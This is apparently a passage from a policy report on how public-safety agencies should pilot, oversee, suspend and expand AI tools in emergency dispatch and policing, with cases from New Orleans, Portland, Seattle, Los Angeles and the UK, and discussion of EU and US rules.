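| A few hours a day | A long run of errors before anyone reviews the calls | Peak load, and whether staff lose the old routine |
| One call type or phone line | Mistakes on the most dangerous calls | Emergencies that arrive on the wrong line |
| A few trained users | Misuse by staff who don't know the tool | How reluctant or new staff will use it |
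| Less authority | Errors that reach a caller before a person sees them | What happens once nobody is checking |

An agency can give a tool one of three levels of authority. At the lowest, the tool only informs staff, as a live transcript does. At the next, it recommends an action that a person must approve, like Seattle's prompt to transfer a patient to the nurse line. At the highest, it acts unless someone overrules it. For example, it might send a caller to a web page while a supervisor watches and has only a few seconds to step in.

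Limiting a tool by call type is hard because nobody knows what a call is about until the caller has spoken, so agencies often limit it by phone line instead. A dispatch centre in Salem, Oregon, is trying an AI assistant on its busiest non-emergency lines for six months. *City testing new AI dispatch system to handle non-emergency calls* (Salem Reporter, 2026) reports nine lines, while *Have a non-emergency?* (Norcross, 2026) reports six. Busy lines produce evidence quickly, but that evidence may not apply well to the quiet lines that serve small towns.

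The number someone calls is also only a rough guide to urgency. In Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), Karl Fasold, who directs the emergency centre in New Orleans, called an AI mistake on 311, the number for city services, "an inconvenience", but said that on 911 someone could die. A mistake is only an inconvenience to a caller asking about the bin collection day, but someone who rings 311 about chest pain faces the same danger as a 911 caller. A tool on 311 therefore still has to recognise emergencies and pass those calls to a person.

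### New Orleans: one question and one accepted answer

Operating limits are the written conditions under which a tool may act, and outside them a person handles the case. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs 911 and 311 in New Orleans, explains its unusually tight limits in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). The tool answers a 911 call only if all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a car crash that someone has already reported and responders know about. It gives the crash's location and asks whether the caller is ringing about it. Any reply other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. The tool tells callers who say "yes" that the centre knows about the crash, asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or can add something, and says they may otherwise hang up.

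Software can check these conditions without interpreting much of what the caller says. The phone system shows whether an operator is free, CAD lists the live crashes, and speech recognition has to pick out one word. The loosest condition is distance. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares, enough for several city blocks. Halving the radius would cut the area to a quarter and catch fewer unrelated callers, but also fewer repeat reports. Mobile phone positions are approximate, so some callers will be wrongly included or excluded whatever the radius.

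The tool has wide authority within this small area because it can end a call without any person having heard it. Seattle's tool, by contrast, covers every medical call but can only make recommendations.

New Orleans probably began live use of its AI tool for 911 calls in autumn 2023, though sources differ. Shreveport Times' *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human* (2026) presented the tool as new and still in testing, but the newspaper later corrected the story. Fasold's statement for OPCD in August 2026 said the agency had used it for two years, which points to 2024. The agency's longer explanation, published the same month, gives autumn 2023, which fits the plan in OPCD's *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First* (2023) to deploy the tool in the last quarter of that year. Wood (2024), in *New Orleans 911 is triaging emergency calls with AI*, still described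 a test in July 2024, so the "two years" may count only the time since the trial phase.

### Three callers near a crash

Suppose a man collapses in a flat 150 metres from a reported crash, and his wife rings 911 while every operator is busy. She tells the automated voice that he isn't breathing, and the tool returns her to the queue. She would have been waiting anyway, so she loses little if she keeps her original place, but OPCD's explanation does not specify whether she does. If she rejoins at the back, everyone who rang during the exchange is ahead of her. The published rule also treats "he isn't breathing" the same as "no", so her answer does not move her forward. An agency copying the design should preserve the caller's place and consider alerting a supervisor when a caller reports something like this.

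Something close to this happened during the Bourbon Street attack, when a man drove a truck into a crowd on New Year's Day 2025. According to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, the tool answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person, and the centre classified the attack as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. This is hard to reconcile with the stated limits, because the first callers about an event cannot be repeating an earlier report. The tool may have matched their calls to an unrelated crash already on the map nearby, the limits may have been looser then, or the account may be imprecise. A log of which conditions the software treated as met on each call would settle such questions.

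A silent caller may be hiding from an attacker or unable to speak. OPCD says that calls go to a person by default, so silence should lead back to the queue, but it explains only what happens when callers reply. The agency needs to set how many seconds the tool waits and decide what happens if the caller hangs up first. Staff normally try to ring back people who hang up before anyone has answered, and they should do the same here. Letting callers respond without speaking would also help. A City of Portland report describes an older automated message that asks mobile 911 callers there to say "911" or press any number.

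The caller who wrongly says "yes" is in the most danger. He may have seen a second crash one street away and assume the tool is asking about that one. Or he may be calling about the right crash without realising that the centre doesn't know about the smoke he can see. The tool invites him to stay on the line if he knows more, but he has to judge whether he does. Fasold said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that most people say thank you and hang up. The centre does not count these as abandoned calls, so nobody rings back. The same can happen when speech recognition mishears a caller, and the corrected newspaper story that OPCD reposted lists strong accents and dialects as a risk.

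Reviewers should concentrate on the calls that ended after a "yes", because every other reply leads to a person. The centre records them all. Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*, a case study by the supplier, reports about 3,500 triaged events in 90 days, or about 39 a day. If each event is one call, a reviewer could listen to all of them. According to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*, OPCD says it audited every call during the trial phase and found that the tool had processed them all properly. A recording will not always reveal a wrong "yes", so reviewers would also have to check whether a second incident appeared nearby in CAD within the few minutes after the call.

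Tight limits also restrict the benefit. The centre takes more than 1,000 emergency calls a day, so 39 calls would be under 4% of the daily total. Estimates of the work saved vary widely. Carbyne expects the tool to deal with 6 of every 20 calls about a crash, while OPCD's figure is 15 to 18. Fasold has put the time saved at two hours a day for the whole centre and, elsewhere, at about an hour a day for each dispatcher. The sources may be counting different things, such as calls answered and calls completed. Another city would need its own baseline to know what to expect.

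### Portland's trial and how it ended

Portland, Oregon, planned to run an automated answerer from the software company Versaterm on its non-emergency line for a couple of hours a day, according to Gibson's *Portland tests artificial intelligence for non-emergency calls*. In June 2023 the city's Bureau of Emergency Communications had 90 call-takers and dispatchers and needed 147 to meet the national standard for answering 911 calls. Staff would review the data daily, and callers could ask for a person at any point. If the system worked as planned, the bureau would extend the hours until the system answered every non-emergency call, probably in July.

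In September, the local television station KGW reported that the bureau had finished a week-long final test and switched the tool off while Versaterm studied the data. The test suggested that about 25% of non-emergency calls did not need a call-taker, and the bureau expected to restart in early October. Versaterm says the first calls went live at the end of December, presumably meaning regular service, since the earlier tests had also been on the public line. It was sensible to switch the tool off to study the results and to accept the delay. But "working as planned" was a weak condition for expanding, because it set no number of misdirected callers that would have stopped the expansion.

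The service ended. In September 2024 the Portland Bureau of Emergency Communications received an innovation award for it at Versaterm's own conference, but by July 2025 the bureau was preparing to seek bids for a replacement, according to its *BOEC Update* (2025). In August 2025, Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix police to use AI to answer non-emergency calls. Is that good?* cited a report by the radio station KJZZ that the tool had "hardware issues" with Portland's outdated phone lines. Sivesind (2025), in *Phoenix Police AI Call Triage Raises Governance Issues*, gives the same explanation. The bureau's updates do not give a reason, but they record that it installed new 911 phones that September, which is consistent with this explanation.

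Judging by the call counts in the updates, the tool may have been switched off in about late April or May 2025, though the Portland Bureau of Emergency Communications does not say so. The bureau counted 25,326 non-emergency calls in May 2023, before the trial, and 16,577 in May 2024, with the tool in service. In 2025 the count rose from 16,219 in April to 21,551 in May and 22,412 in June, though part of the rise may be seasonal. In June 2026 the bureau was finalising a contract for a new system and hoped to start it early in the autumn, probably more than a year after the old one stopped.

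Portland's staged start guarded against wrong answers, but the reported cause of failure was the phone system, and a few hours of use a day may not have strained it enough to reveal the problem. Phoenix, which bought the same product, upgraded its phones first. It then ran a limited public rollout before the full launch in August 2025, and planned weekly reviews and formal evaluations after 30, 60 and 90 days.

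### Westcomm's limits and missing phases

Westcomm, which dispatches for six communities in western Massachusetts, had not yet started using its AI tool when Firehouse described its plans in 2026, but officials hoped to start within two months. The article calls the rollout phased but lists no phases. Under the operating limits Westcomm has described, people will handle medical calls, including calls from medical alarm companies and calls about an older person who has slid to the floor and only needs help getting up. Staff will have a "scram button" that diverts a call to a dispatcher, and supervisors can watch conversations as they happen.

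The deputy director, Anthony Massoia, tested the system's limits by calling with a noise complaint and then describing a fight, and the system brought in a dispatcher. His test covered a case that a restriction by call type would hide, a call that changes type partway through. Live supervision is less certain to work. Westcomm's business line took 79,500 calls in the first half of 2026, about 440 a day, and even a minority of those could be more than a busy supervisor can follow.

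Limits on what the tool may do control what can go wrong on a single call. Introducing it in phases also controls how many callers depend on it before anyone has looked at the results. Westcomm could do both by starting with permit questions on weekday mornings, reviewing every call for two weeks, and then deciding whether to add animal control or evenings.

### Willing sites make poor samples

An agency that can choose its first district will usually pick one with an enthusiastic manager and enough staff. London's ambulance service first tried its 1992 dispatch system in its most supportive division. Starting in such a district is safer because people there will report faults and can take the work back from the tool. But the results will tend to overstate how well the tool would work in other districts, where managers are less enthusiastic and staff are scarcer.

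Hunt Allcott's 2015 study, *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured this problem in energy conservation, using 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million American households. In each trial, a utility and the company Opower sent some customers reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott used detailed data from the first 10 sites to predict the savings at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high.

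Each trial was randomised, so it was a fair test of the reports at its own site, but the utilities that joined early were not chosen at random. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded to it more strongly. Utilities also began with households that used a lot of energy and had more to save, so the effect shrank as they extended the reports to everyone else. Ten successful replications did not remove the bias, because all ten sites shared it.

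The same thing could happen with a public-safety tool. Suppose two of a region's ten call centres are well staffed, and an automated answerer prevents 6 missed emergencies per 10,000 calls there because someone picks up every handoff immediately. In the other eight, handoffs wait in a queue and the tool causes 1 extra missed emergency per 10,000 calls. A pilot in the two well-staffed centres would show a benefit of 6 per 10,000. If all ten centres are of equal size, the average benefit across the region is only (2 × 6 − 8 × 1)/10 = 0.4 per 10,000, and the tool does harm in eight of them.

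Some early adopters are short of staff. Portland had far fewer staff than it needed, and Fasold has estimated that New Orleans is about 40% short. This introduces a different bias, because a centre with long queues has more to gain from anything that shortens them. News of early results can also keep circulating after an agency has dropped the tool. When Phoenix launched its tool in August 2025, a statement published by the City of Phoenix recalled Portland's success with software that had handled 24,000 calls in a month, although Portland had already stopped using it.

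A practical approach is to start with a willing site, for safety, and then try a difficult one before deciding anything about the rest. The second site should differ from the first in whatever is most likely to matter, such as staff vacancies, languages or the age of the phone system. If several sites could safely go next, the agency can draw lots among them.

### Letting a draw set the order

A stepped-wedge trial extends this idea to a whole rollout. Every district gets the tool eventually, but a random draw decides when. Here six districts cross over two at a time:

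| Districts, in the order drawn | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and F | Old way | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| A and D | Old way | Old way | Tool | Tool |
| B and E | Old way | Old way | Old way | Tool |

The design suits an agency that has to stagger the rollout anyway because it can train only two districts at once. Until the last step, the agency can compare districts using the tool with districts still working the old way in the same weeks, which a simple before-and-after comparison does not allow.

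OPB's *Dying on hold* (2022) reports that waiting times surged immediately after Portland's emergency centre switched to new scripts for fire and medical calls in May 2021. Dispatchers blamed the scripts, and one predicted that managers would blame rising call volume. Call volume and staff shortages were both increasing at the time. Because the whole centre switched on one day, nobody was still using the old scripts for comparison.

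For example, suppose all six districts begin with 10 missed emergencies per 1,000 emergency calls. New recruits reduce the rate by 1 in every two-month period, and the tool reduces it by another 1 wherever it is in use. Districts C and F go from 10 to 8 when they start using the tool, so a before-and-after comparison gives a reduction of 2, twice the tool's real effect. Comparing districts within months 3 and 4 gives the correct reduction of 1, because C and F have a rate of 8 and the other four have a rate of 9.

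Pooling the results carelessly is worse still. Over the whole trial, the average is 6.7 with the tool and 9.3 without it, a difference of nearly 2.7, because most of the use of the tool comes late, when the recruits have already improved the service. The analysis therefore has to allow for the calendar. The usual model is

missed emergencies = district's usual level + effect of the period + θ × (1 with the tool, 0 without),

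where θ is the effect of the tool, here −1.

This works only if time affects all the districts in roughly the same way. If a hospital closes in district B during month 5, the model has no term for the closure, so its estimate will count part of the damage as a result of B not having the tool. The estimate can also be misleading if the tool's effect grows with practice. Penda's clinics in Kenya saw little improvement until coaching took effect, and a trial with short steps would have mixed the weak early results with the later ones.

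Staff who move between districts can make the tool's benefit look smaller than it is. If a quarter of the calls in districts still waiting for the tool go to dispatchers who have learned better questions from it, and those dispatchers keep the full benefit, the measured difference will be three-quarters of the real one. In many cities, one room answers calls from every district, so separating the districts would mean separating the staff. Randomising by call is usually easier in those cities.

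Six districts are also very few for measuring the tool's effect. There are 90 ways to draw them in pairs, so a useless tool would still have about a 1 in 90 chance of getting the order that makes it look best. A large effect could stand out despite this, but a modest one probably would not, however many calls each district takes. The draw decides only the order in which districts cross over, so each crossing still needs a gate.

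### Who goes first

The district that pilots a tool takes a risk partly for the benefit of the others. In the earlier example, nobody notices a fault until the tenth error. A citywide launch would harm about one person in each of the ten districts, while a pilot would harm ten people in the pilot district and let the other nine districts get a corrected tool.

These callers have usually had no say in the matter, which raises separate questions about public consent. In New Orleans, callers are not explicitly told that they are speaking to software, according to Government Technology, although the voice is obviously not human.

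A low number of complaints is a bad reason to choose a district to go first, because complaints are one of the ways an agency learns of errors. A district far from the nearest hospital is also a bad choice, because delays there do more harm. Drawing lots among the districts that are safe enough to start is fairer than letting managers choose, and the agency can let a district that went first with one tool go last with the next.

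The first district should also get extra help in return, mainly closer checking and more people ready to take over calls. If that help ends with the pilot, later districts will use a tool whose good results depended partly on staff they do not have. Before adding a second district, the agency should therefore withdraw the extra staff from the first while still reviewing its calls closely.

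## Who may approve, oversee and stop a pilot

Limits on a pilot protect callers only if somebody has the authority to enforce them. Before live use begins, the agency should name who may approve, suspend, resume and renew the pilot, and who may change its limits.

| Decision | Who should make it | What they put on record | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the pilot | The elected council or an oversight board, at the chief's request | Purpose, place, tasks, number of devices, end date, conditions for stopping | The pilot does not start |
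| Tighten the limits | The pilot's manager | The change and the reason | The old limits stay |
| Widen the limits | Whoever approved the pilot | Results so far, and tests of the new use | The old limits stay |
| Suspend at once | Any shift supervisor | The time and one line of explanation | The tool keeps running |
| Resume | The manager, a medical or legal lead, and someone from outside the project | Cause, repair, test result, people affected | The tool stays off |
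| Renew after the end date | Whoever approved the pilot | The evaluation | The pilot ends |

Suspending a tool should be the easiest of these decisions to make, because it is the only one where doing nothing leaves a suspect tool running. A department head can approve software that gives out opening hours without a council vote, but the council should vote on a tool that can delay an ambulance or lead police to stop someone. Someone also needs to be responsible for suppliers' updates, because a new version may widen the tool's limits without anyone at the agency asking for it, for example by handling a call type that the old version passed to staff.

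### Suspending alone, resuming together

Supervisors should be free to suspend a tool on suspicion, and managers should not reprimand them for false alarms. A night supervisor may have only a few odd calls to go on and no manager awake to consult. In an earlier example, a good tool averted one serious outcome every ten days, and a harmful tool caused four in the same period. Suspending the good tool for eight hours would lead to an expected 0.1 × 8/24, or about 0.033, serious outcomes. Letting the harmful tool run for three days over a holiday weekend because only a committee can stop it would lead to an expected 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. It would take 36 needless suspensions to do as much harm as that one delay.

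The calculation assumes that staff can take the calls back. If only two people are on duty during a storm, switching off an answering tool could leave emergency callers in a queue. A supervisor should be able to suspend part of a tool, such as its handling of one type of call, and should know which extra staff to call in.

Letting staff ignore the tool does not replace the authority to stop a pilot. In *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), an assistant fire chief says the city's dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring an AI prompt. That freedom may protect one caller, but another dispatcher may accept the same bad prompt on a later call.

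Restarting the tool is rarely as urgent as stopping it, and by then there is a reason to doubt the tool. With the same figures, it should stay off as long as the chance that it is still harmful exceeds 20%. A supervisor who has seen one shift can seldom judge that risk, and a long queue gives her a reason to want the tool back. Somebody has to find the cause, test the repair on the calls that exposed the fault, and trace the people it affected. The pilot's manager can organise this work but has a stake in the pilot's success, so someone outside the project should also have to agree to the restart. They should meet within a fixed time, perhaps three working days, because supervisors may otherwise hesitate to suspend a useful tool for fear of losing it for months.

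### Pilots that end unless someone renews them

An expiry clause ends permission to use the tool on a fixed date unless the body that granted it votes to renew. Supporters of the tool must therefore produce evidence before that date, whereas without the clause opponents must gather the votes to remove it.

A recent decision in Los Angeles shows how much this difference can matter. In September 2026 the city's appointed police commissioners approved a three-month pilot of Axon licence-plate readers on streetlights. The city council voted 10–4 on 6 October to take over the decision, according to MyNewsLA's *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's $235-million deal with license plate reader company put on hold* (2026) describes the same vote as overruling the whole Axon contract. A motion on 27 October to send the pilot back to the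 commissioners for stronger safeguards failed 9–6 because it needed ten votes, so the pilot will go ahead, according to MyNewsLA's *Divided LA Council Moves Ahead with ALPR Pilot Program* (2026).

The commissioners' approval stood because two-thirds of the council did not object. If the pilot had needed a council majority, the same fifteen votes would have stopped it.

Hugo Soto-Martínez, who led the attempt, wanted an independent audit of how police had used plate data, board oversight of data sharing, and fewer staff with access. John Lee, who supported the pilot, asked the commissioners to audit its results and check the safeguards before expanding it or making it permanent. An expiry clause would be stronger than a request for an audit, which has no stated consequence if the commissioners ignore it. With an expiry clause, permission would lapse if they did nothing. MyNewsLA lists privacy,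 retention and access among the audit topics, but not how many alerts were false.

Even the size of the pilot is unclear from press reports. MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026) reports 30 cameras, and the later vote concerned a single council district. The Los Angeles Times' *Amid Flock backlash, LAPD moves forward with license plate readers* (2026) describes hundreds of readers around the city. A published approval that states the number of cameras and the streets would settle this and let residents notice if more appeared.

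Councils can examine a tool before a pilot and still have no say when it becomes a full programme. In 2023 the Los Angeles council delayed accepting a robot dog for the police by 60 days because its president wanted to see the policies first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *City Council delays vote on LAPD robot dog for 2 months* (2023). In October 2026 councilmember Eunisses Hernandez complained that the robot had gone from a pilot to a full programme without the council's input.

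Whether a pilot needs approval should depend on what the tool does rather than its price. A council that controls departments mainly through their budgets may never review a free tool. The streetlight pilot costs Los Angeles nothing, and a police charity offered to pay nearly $280,000 for the robot.

Expiry dates can also lead to rushed decisions. Denver's contract with Flock Safety for license plate readers had just over a week left when the council considered replacing it with one from Axon. Several members felt rushed and the council postponed the vote, according to Denver7's *Denver City Council postpones decision on new license plate reader contract*. An evaluation should reach the council at least six weeks before the end date, and the agency must be able to work without the tool if the vote comes late, because otherwise members will renew for lack of an alternative.

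### Milwaukee's missing policy

Milwaukee's police did not own facial recognition software, but they sent images to outside agencies that did and asked for possible matches. Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, reports that the practice began before late 2022, that records go back only to 2024, and that managers gave officers verbal instructions. The department disclosed the practice in April 2025 and continued it. In February 2026 the Fire and Police Commission, which oversees the department, heard more than three hours of public testimony. Its acting chair said she had not known that the police were still borrowing the technology. The next day the department announced a voluntary moratorium on all use of facial recognition.

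A 2023 state law had divided the power to intervene between the commission and the council. The commission lost its authority to write police policy but could still issue directives to the chief. The council could now amend the department's written procedures by a two-thirds vote, but the department had none for facial recognition. The chief said he was "slow walking" the policy to hear more opinions. The delay kept the council from acting while officers went on using the tool.

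A rule against live use without a written procedure, including use through another agency, would have closed this gap. The chief imposed the moratorium himself, and Jannene mentions no condition for lifting it. A directive from the commission would bind him and could specify who must agree before officers resume use.

### The European Union's rules

The list of high-risk AI systems in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes those intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, fire or medical services or decide their priority, and to triage emergency patients. Seattle's prompts and the Swedish risk score would both fit. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. This exemption might cover plain transcription, but it does not apply to systems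 that profile individuals.

Article 14 covers human oversight, mainly by setting design requirements. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. On an emergency line, a safe state has to mean that callers reach a person.

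Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must also report serious incidents immediately, keep logs for at least six months, and inform people when the system helps to make decisions about them. The article does not specify which employee may suspend the system or who may restart it, so each agency has to decide.

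Article 60 covers real-world testing before a system goes on the market or into service. The provider must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

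People taking part in a test under Article 60 must normally give informed consent. Law enforcement is exempt where asking for consent would make the test impossible, provided the test does participants no harm. These conditions suit live medical calls badly, because someone reporting a stroke can hardly consider a consent form and an ambulance service is not ordinarily law enforcement. Many pilots would fall outside Article 60 anyway. A city that tries out a product already on sale is using it in the ordinary sense, so the duties in Article 26 apply however small the pilot.

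These duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July and postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for emergency-call systems. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, a European ambulance service that keeps a doubtful tool running may breach data-protection or medical-device law, but not Article 26.

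### The United States: a federal memorandum and a city ordinance

The nearest American equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies only, so a county's 911 centre can ignore it or borrow from it. It applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies using such AI must:

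- test it before deployment and write an impact assessment;
- monitor it in use and train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal;
- seek feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had a year to comply, and they must stop using a high-impact tool that does not meet these requirements.

Memorandum M-25-21 exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and centrally tracks them. People should receive notice and a chance to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption makes it easier to gather evidence, but it relaxes the rules when the agency knows least about the tool. Opting out is also impractical for someone reporting a heart attack. A city that copies the memorandum should therefore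 require testing, monitoring and human oversight from the first live call. It should also check that the text is current, since M-25-21 replaced a memorandum that was barely a year old.

Some cities have binding rules of their own. Chapter 14.18 of Seattle's municipal code covers technologies that observe or analyse identifiable people in ways likely to raise concerns about civil liberties, racial equity or social justice. A department that wants to acquire one must write a surveillance impact report, consult the public and obtain the council's approval. City staff concluded in an annual assessment that the law contributes to Seattle's racial equity goals.

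### How Seattle's AI avoided review

The city has applied the ordinance to fire department software before. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022) examined the department's CAD system for the city auditor. That system recommends which units to send, based on the problem and location the caller reports. Corti's software analyzes the call itself, but the city had not assessed it under the ordinance when Beekman reported on it in June 2026. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman that he did not see how the department could avoid a review.

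The fire department expanded the tool's role in steps, without disclosing this to callers or holding a public review. It signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and at first used the AI only to check the quality of completed calls. Live prompts began in December 2023. In 2025 the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, said the next step was to turn the system on for more serious calls.

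The 2019 memo warning of bias came from a technology officer in the city government, as The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* reports. Live use apparently began before the city had completed the equity reviews the memo recommended, according to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary produced with AI tools. FireRescue1 reported in November that experts want the department to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation.

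Written conditions for expansion might have changed the discussion. Sayre had hoped the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at similar rates. He acknowledged that this did not happen, but still said his team had "validated that this AI system can work". In a Corti news release he credited the prompts with a 50% rise in transfers to the nurse line, a figure the department later corrected to 32%. The rise would be an improvement only if the additional patients were safe to transfer, and the department had no figures on outcomes.

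In June, Assistant Chief Chris Lombard said patients' confidential information was not at risk. He promised openness from then on, starting with a planned note-taking tool that would go through "the whole city process". The mayor's office said it was developing a framework that would also cover uses the city had already authorised. According to NewsBreak, the city replied in November that dispatchers make the final decisions and have training in fairness, and that the mayor's office will publish an update on all city uses of AI in early 2027.

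The dispatcher's final authority matters because a dispatcher can reject a prompt that is obviously wrong, but it does not address the 2019 warning. If the software suggested the nurse line more often for callers with strong accents, a dispatcher handling one call at a time could not see the pattern. By early 2027 the prompts will have been in use for more than three years.

### Trials in London and South Wales

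British police tested live facial recognition in a series of trials, and an independent review and a court later examined what these trials had involved. The cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. London's Metropolitan Police held ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six and published their review in 2019. They analysed 42 matches, of which staff rejected 16 and judged 26 credible enough to act on. Officers lost four of these 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Even after the human check, only eight of those stopped had been matched correctly, and 14, nearly two-thirds, were the wrong people.

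Fussey and Murray also objected that the trials mixed research with ordinary policing. Officers could arrest people during the trials, and passers-by had no real chance to refuse, since avoiding the cameras could look suspicious. They thought it highly possible that a court would find the trials unlawful because no law explicitly authorised them. Nobody was obliged to act on their independent review. The police rejected its tone and conclusions, and in January 2020 they announced that they would begin operational use.

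In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled on similar trials by South Wales Police. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face the cameras had probably scanned twice in Cardiff, brought the case. The court found the force's use of the cameras unlawful on three grounds. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The data protection assessment was deficient. And the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

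The court ruled that the force had broken its equality duty by failing to check whether the software was biased, and that the supplier's commercial secrecy was no excuse. It neither found the software biased nor banned the technology, and it rejected Bridges' argument that the use had been disproportionate. The judgment does not bind American cities, but the court treated leaving a question about bias unanswered as a failing in itself, which is also the complaint against Seattle.

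British police have since returned to the technology under tighter guidance. In 2022 the College of Policing published national guidance on watchlists and locations, and in 2023 government scientists tested the software for differences between groups. The Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025, more than nine years after London's first trial.

### Do pilots make a contested tool normal?

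That sequence supports the common objection that by the time anyone asks the public about a pilot, the cameras are up, officers rely on them, and the debate is about how to use the tool instead of whether to have it. Katie Leonard, a Denver resident, told her council that normalising such technologies and arguing over single contracts would lead towards an "AI-powered police state". Even people who reject her prediction can recognise the process she described in Los Angeles, where Bob Blumenfield supported the pilot in his district partly because his constituents pointed out that neighbouring districts already had the cameras.

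The argument for pilots is that without them the public has to choose between suppliers' promises and critics' fears. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project told Milwaukee's commission that facial recognition had real risks and unproven benefits, and she recommended a community-led plan that began with a pilot. The Copenhagen trial also showed that accurate alerts changed little, which no public hearing could have revealed.

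Live use alone does not produce such evidence. Denver's officials credit Flock's cameras with helping police recover 446 stolen vehicles and make 528 arrests since the summer of 2024. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how many of these recoveries and arrests police would have made without the cameras, and the figures do not include people officers stopped by mistake.

Adoption can also be reversed. San Diego's council voted unanimously to end its use of Flock, whose local network had 500 cameras, although attempts to ban plate readers had failed as recently as June, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*. The vote came after press reports of misuse and lawsuits alleging that misidentifications had led to wrongful arrests and a police shooting, not after a planned evaluation. Across the country, about 100 cities have switched off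 Flock cameras, cancelled contracts or rejected new ones, according to a crowdsourced count that the Los Angeles Times cites. Several then signed with another supplier for the same kind of tool.

Some safeguards answer the objection because they keep it possible to refuse the tool. A public vote before the first live use lets people decide before anyone depends on the tool. An expiry date makes removal the default, provided staff can still work the old way and the contract lets the city leave. An independent evaluation helps if it has a comparison group and the city has promised to publish the results whatever they are.

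Accuracy tests, shorter data retention and a human who makes the final decision can all reduce harm, but they do not answer the objection, because a city would want them just as much for a tool it had already decided to keep. Limiting the pilot's size does not answer it either, because people who get used to thirty cameras can come to see three hundred more as ordinary.

How much a pilot can settle depends on what people disagree about. Even a plate reader that never made a mistake would record where people drive, so testing its accuracy would not address an objection to that record. The council should first decide whether to allow the recording, and run a pilot only if it does. With emergency calls, most residents probably want faster help, and the dispute is largely about whether the tool provides it and for whom, which a pilot can determine. However, as the law professor Ryan Calo told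 Beekman, people call 911 because they have to. Since individual callers cannot refuse, the city should tell the public about the pilot and obtain approval before using the tool on any call.

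## Deciding whether to expand, hold or stop

Approval lets a pilot begin, but at each later gate the agency has to judge from the results whether more callers should depend on the tool. A hold keeps the pilot at its present size while staff collect more cases or repair a fault. The agency needs to write down its conditions for expanding, holding or stopping before the first live call, because afterwards people who want the tool can pick whichever figures favour it.

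### What a gate contains

Suppose a county's AI assistant answers 250 non-emergency calls a day, and 2% of them, or five a day, turn out to be emergencies. Call-takers doing the same work missed 1% of such emergencies. The county's gate could look like this:

| Part of the gate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Safety | The evidence favours a miss rate of 1%, the call-takers' own rate, over a rate of 2% |
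| Benefit | Staff answer at least 2 percentage points more 911 calls within 15 seconds, and no more callers than before ring back within a day |
| Groups of callers | Two missed emergencies in one group lead to a hold; the tool does not expand to any group with fewer than 60 emergencies on record |
| Minimum number | 300 emergencies, each traced to its outcome |
| Decision-maker | The chair of the oversight board puts the medical director's written advice to a vote within 30 days; without a vote, the pilot stays at its present size until its end date |

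The safety measure is the share of emergencies that the tool misses. Dividing the misses by all calls instead would give a low rate even if the tool missed every emergency. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office, sets a floor of 95% accuracy for the most critical uses. On this county's line, a tool that treated every caller as routine would meet that floor, with 98% accuracy, and miss every emergency. The reference model also requires such tools to refuse 98% of unsafe or out-of-scope requests, a test that would expose the fault if the test set contained enough emergencies. Its system of bands is more useful here. A department sets two thresholds before launch, pauses the service if results fall below the lower one, and makes repairs if they fall between the two.

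The benefit measure should reflect what the public gains. Taylor reported that the assistant in Craighead County, Arkansas, took close to 5,000 non-emergency calls in almost two months and cut dispatchers' load by 56% over 30 days. That saves a lot of work, but it helps someone with an emergency only if dispatchers now answer 911 sooner, which the published figures don't cover.

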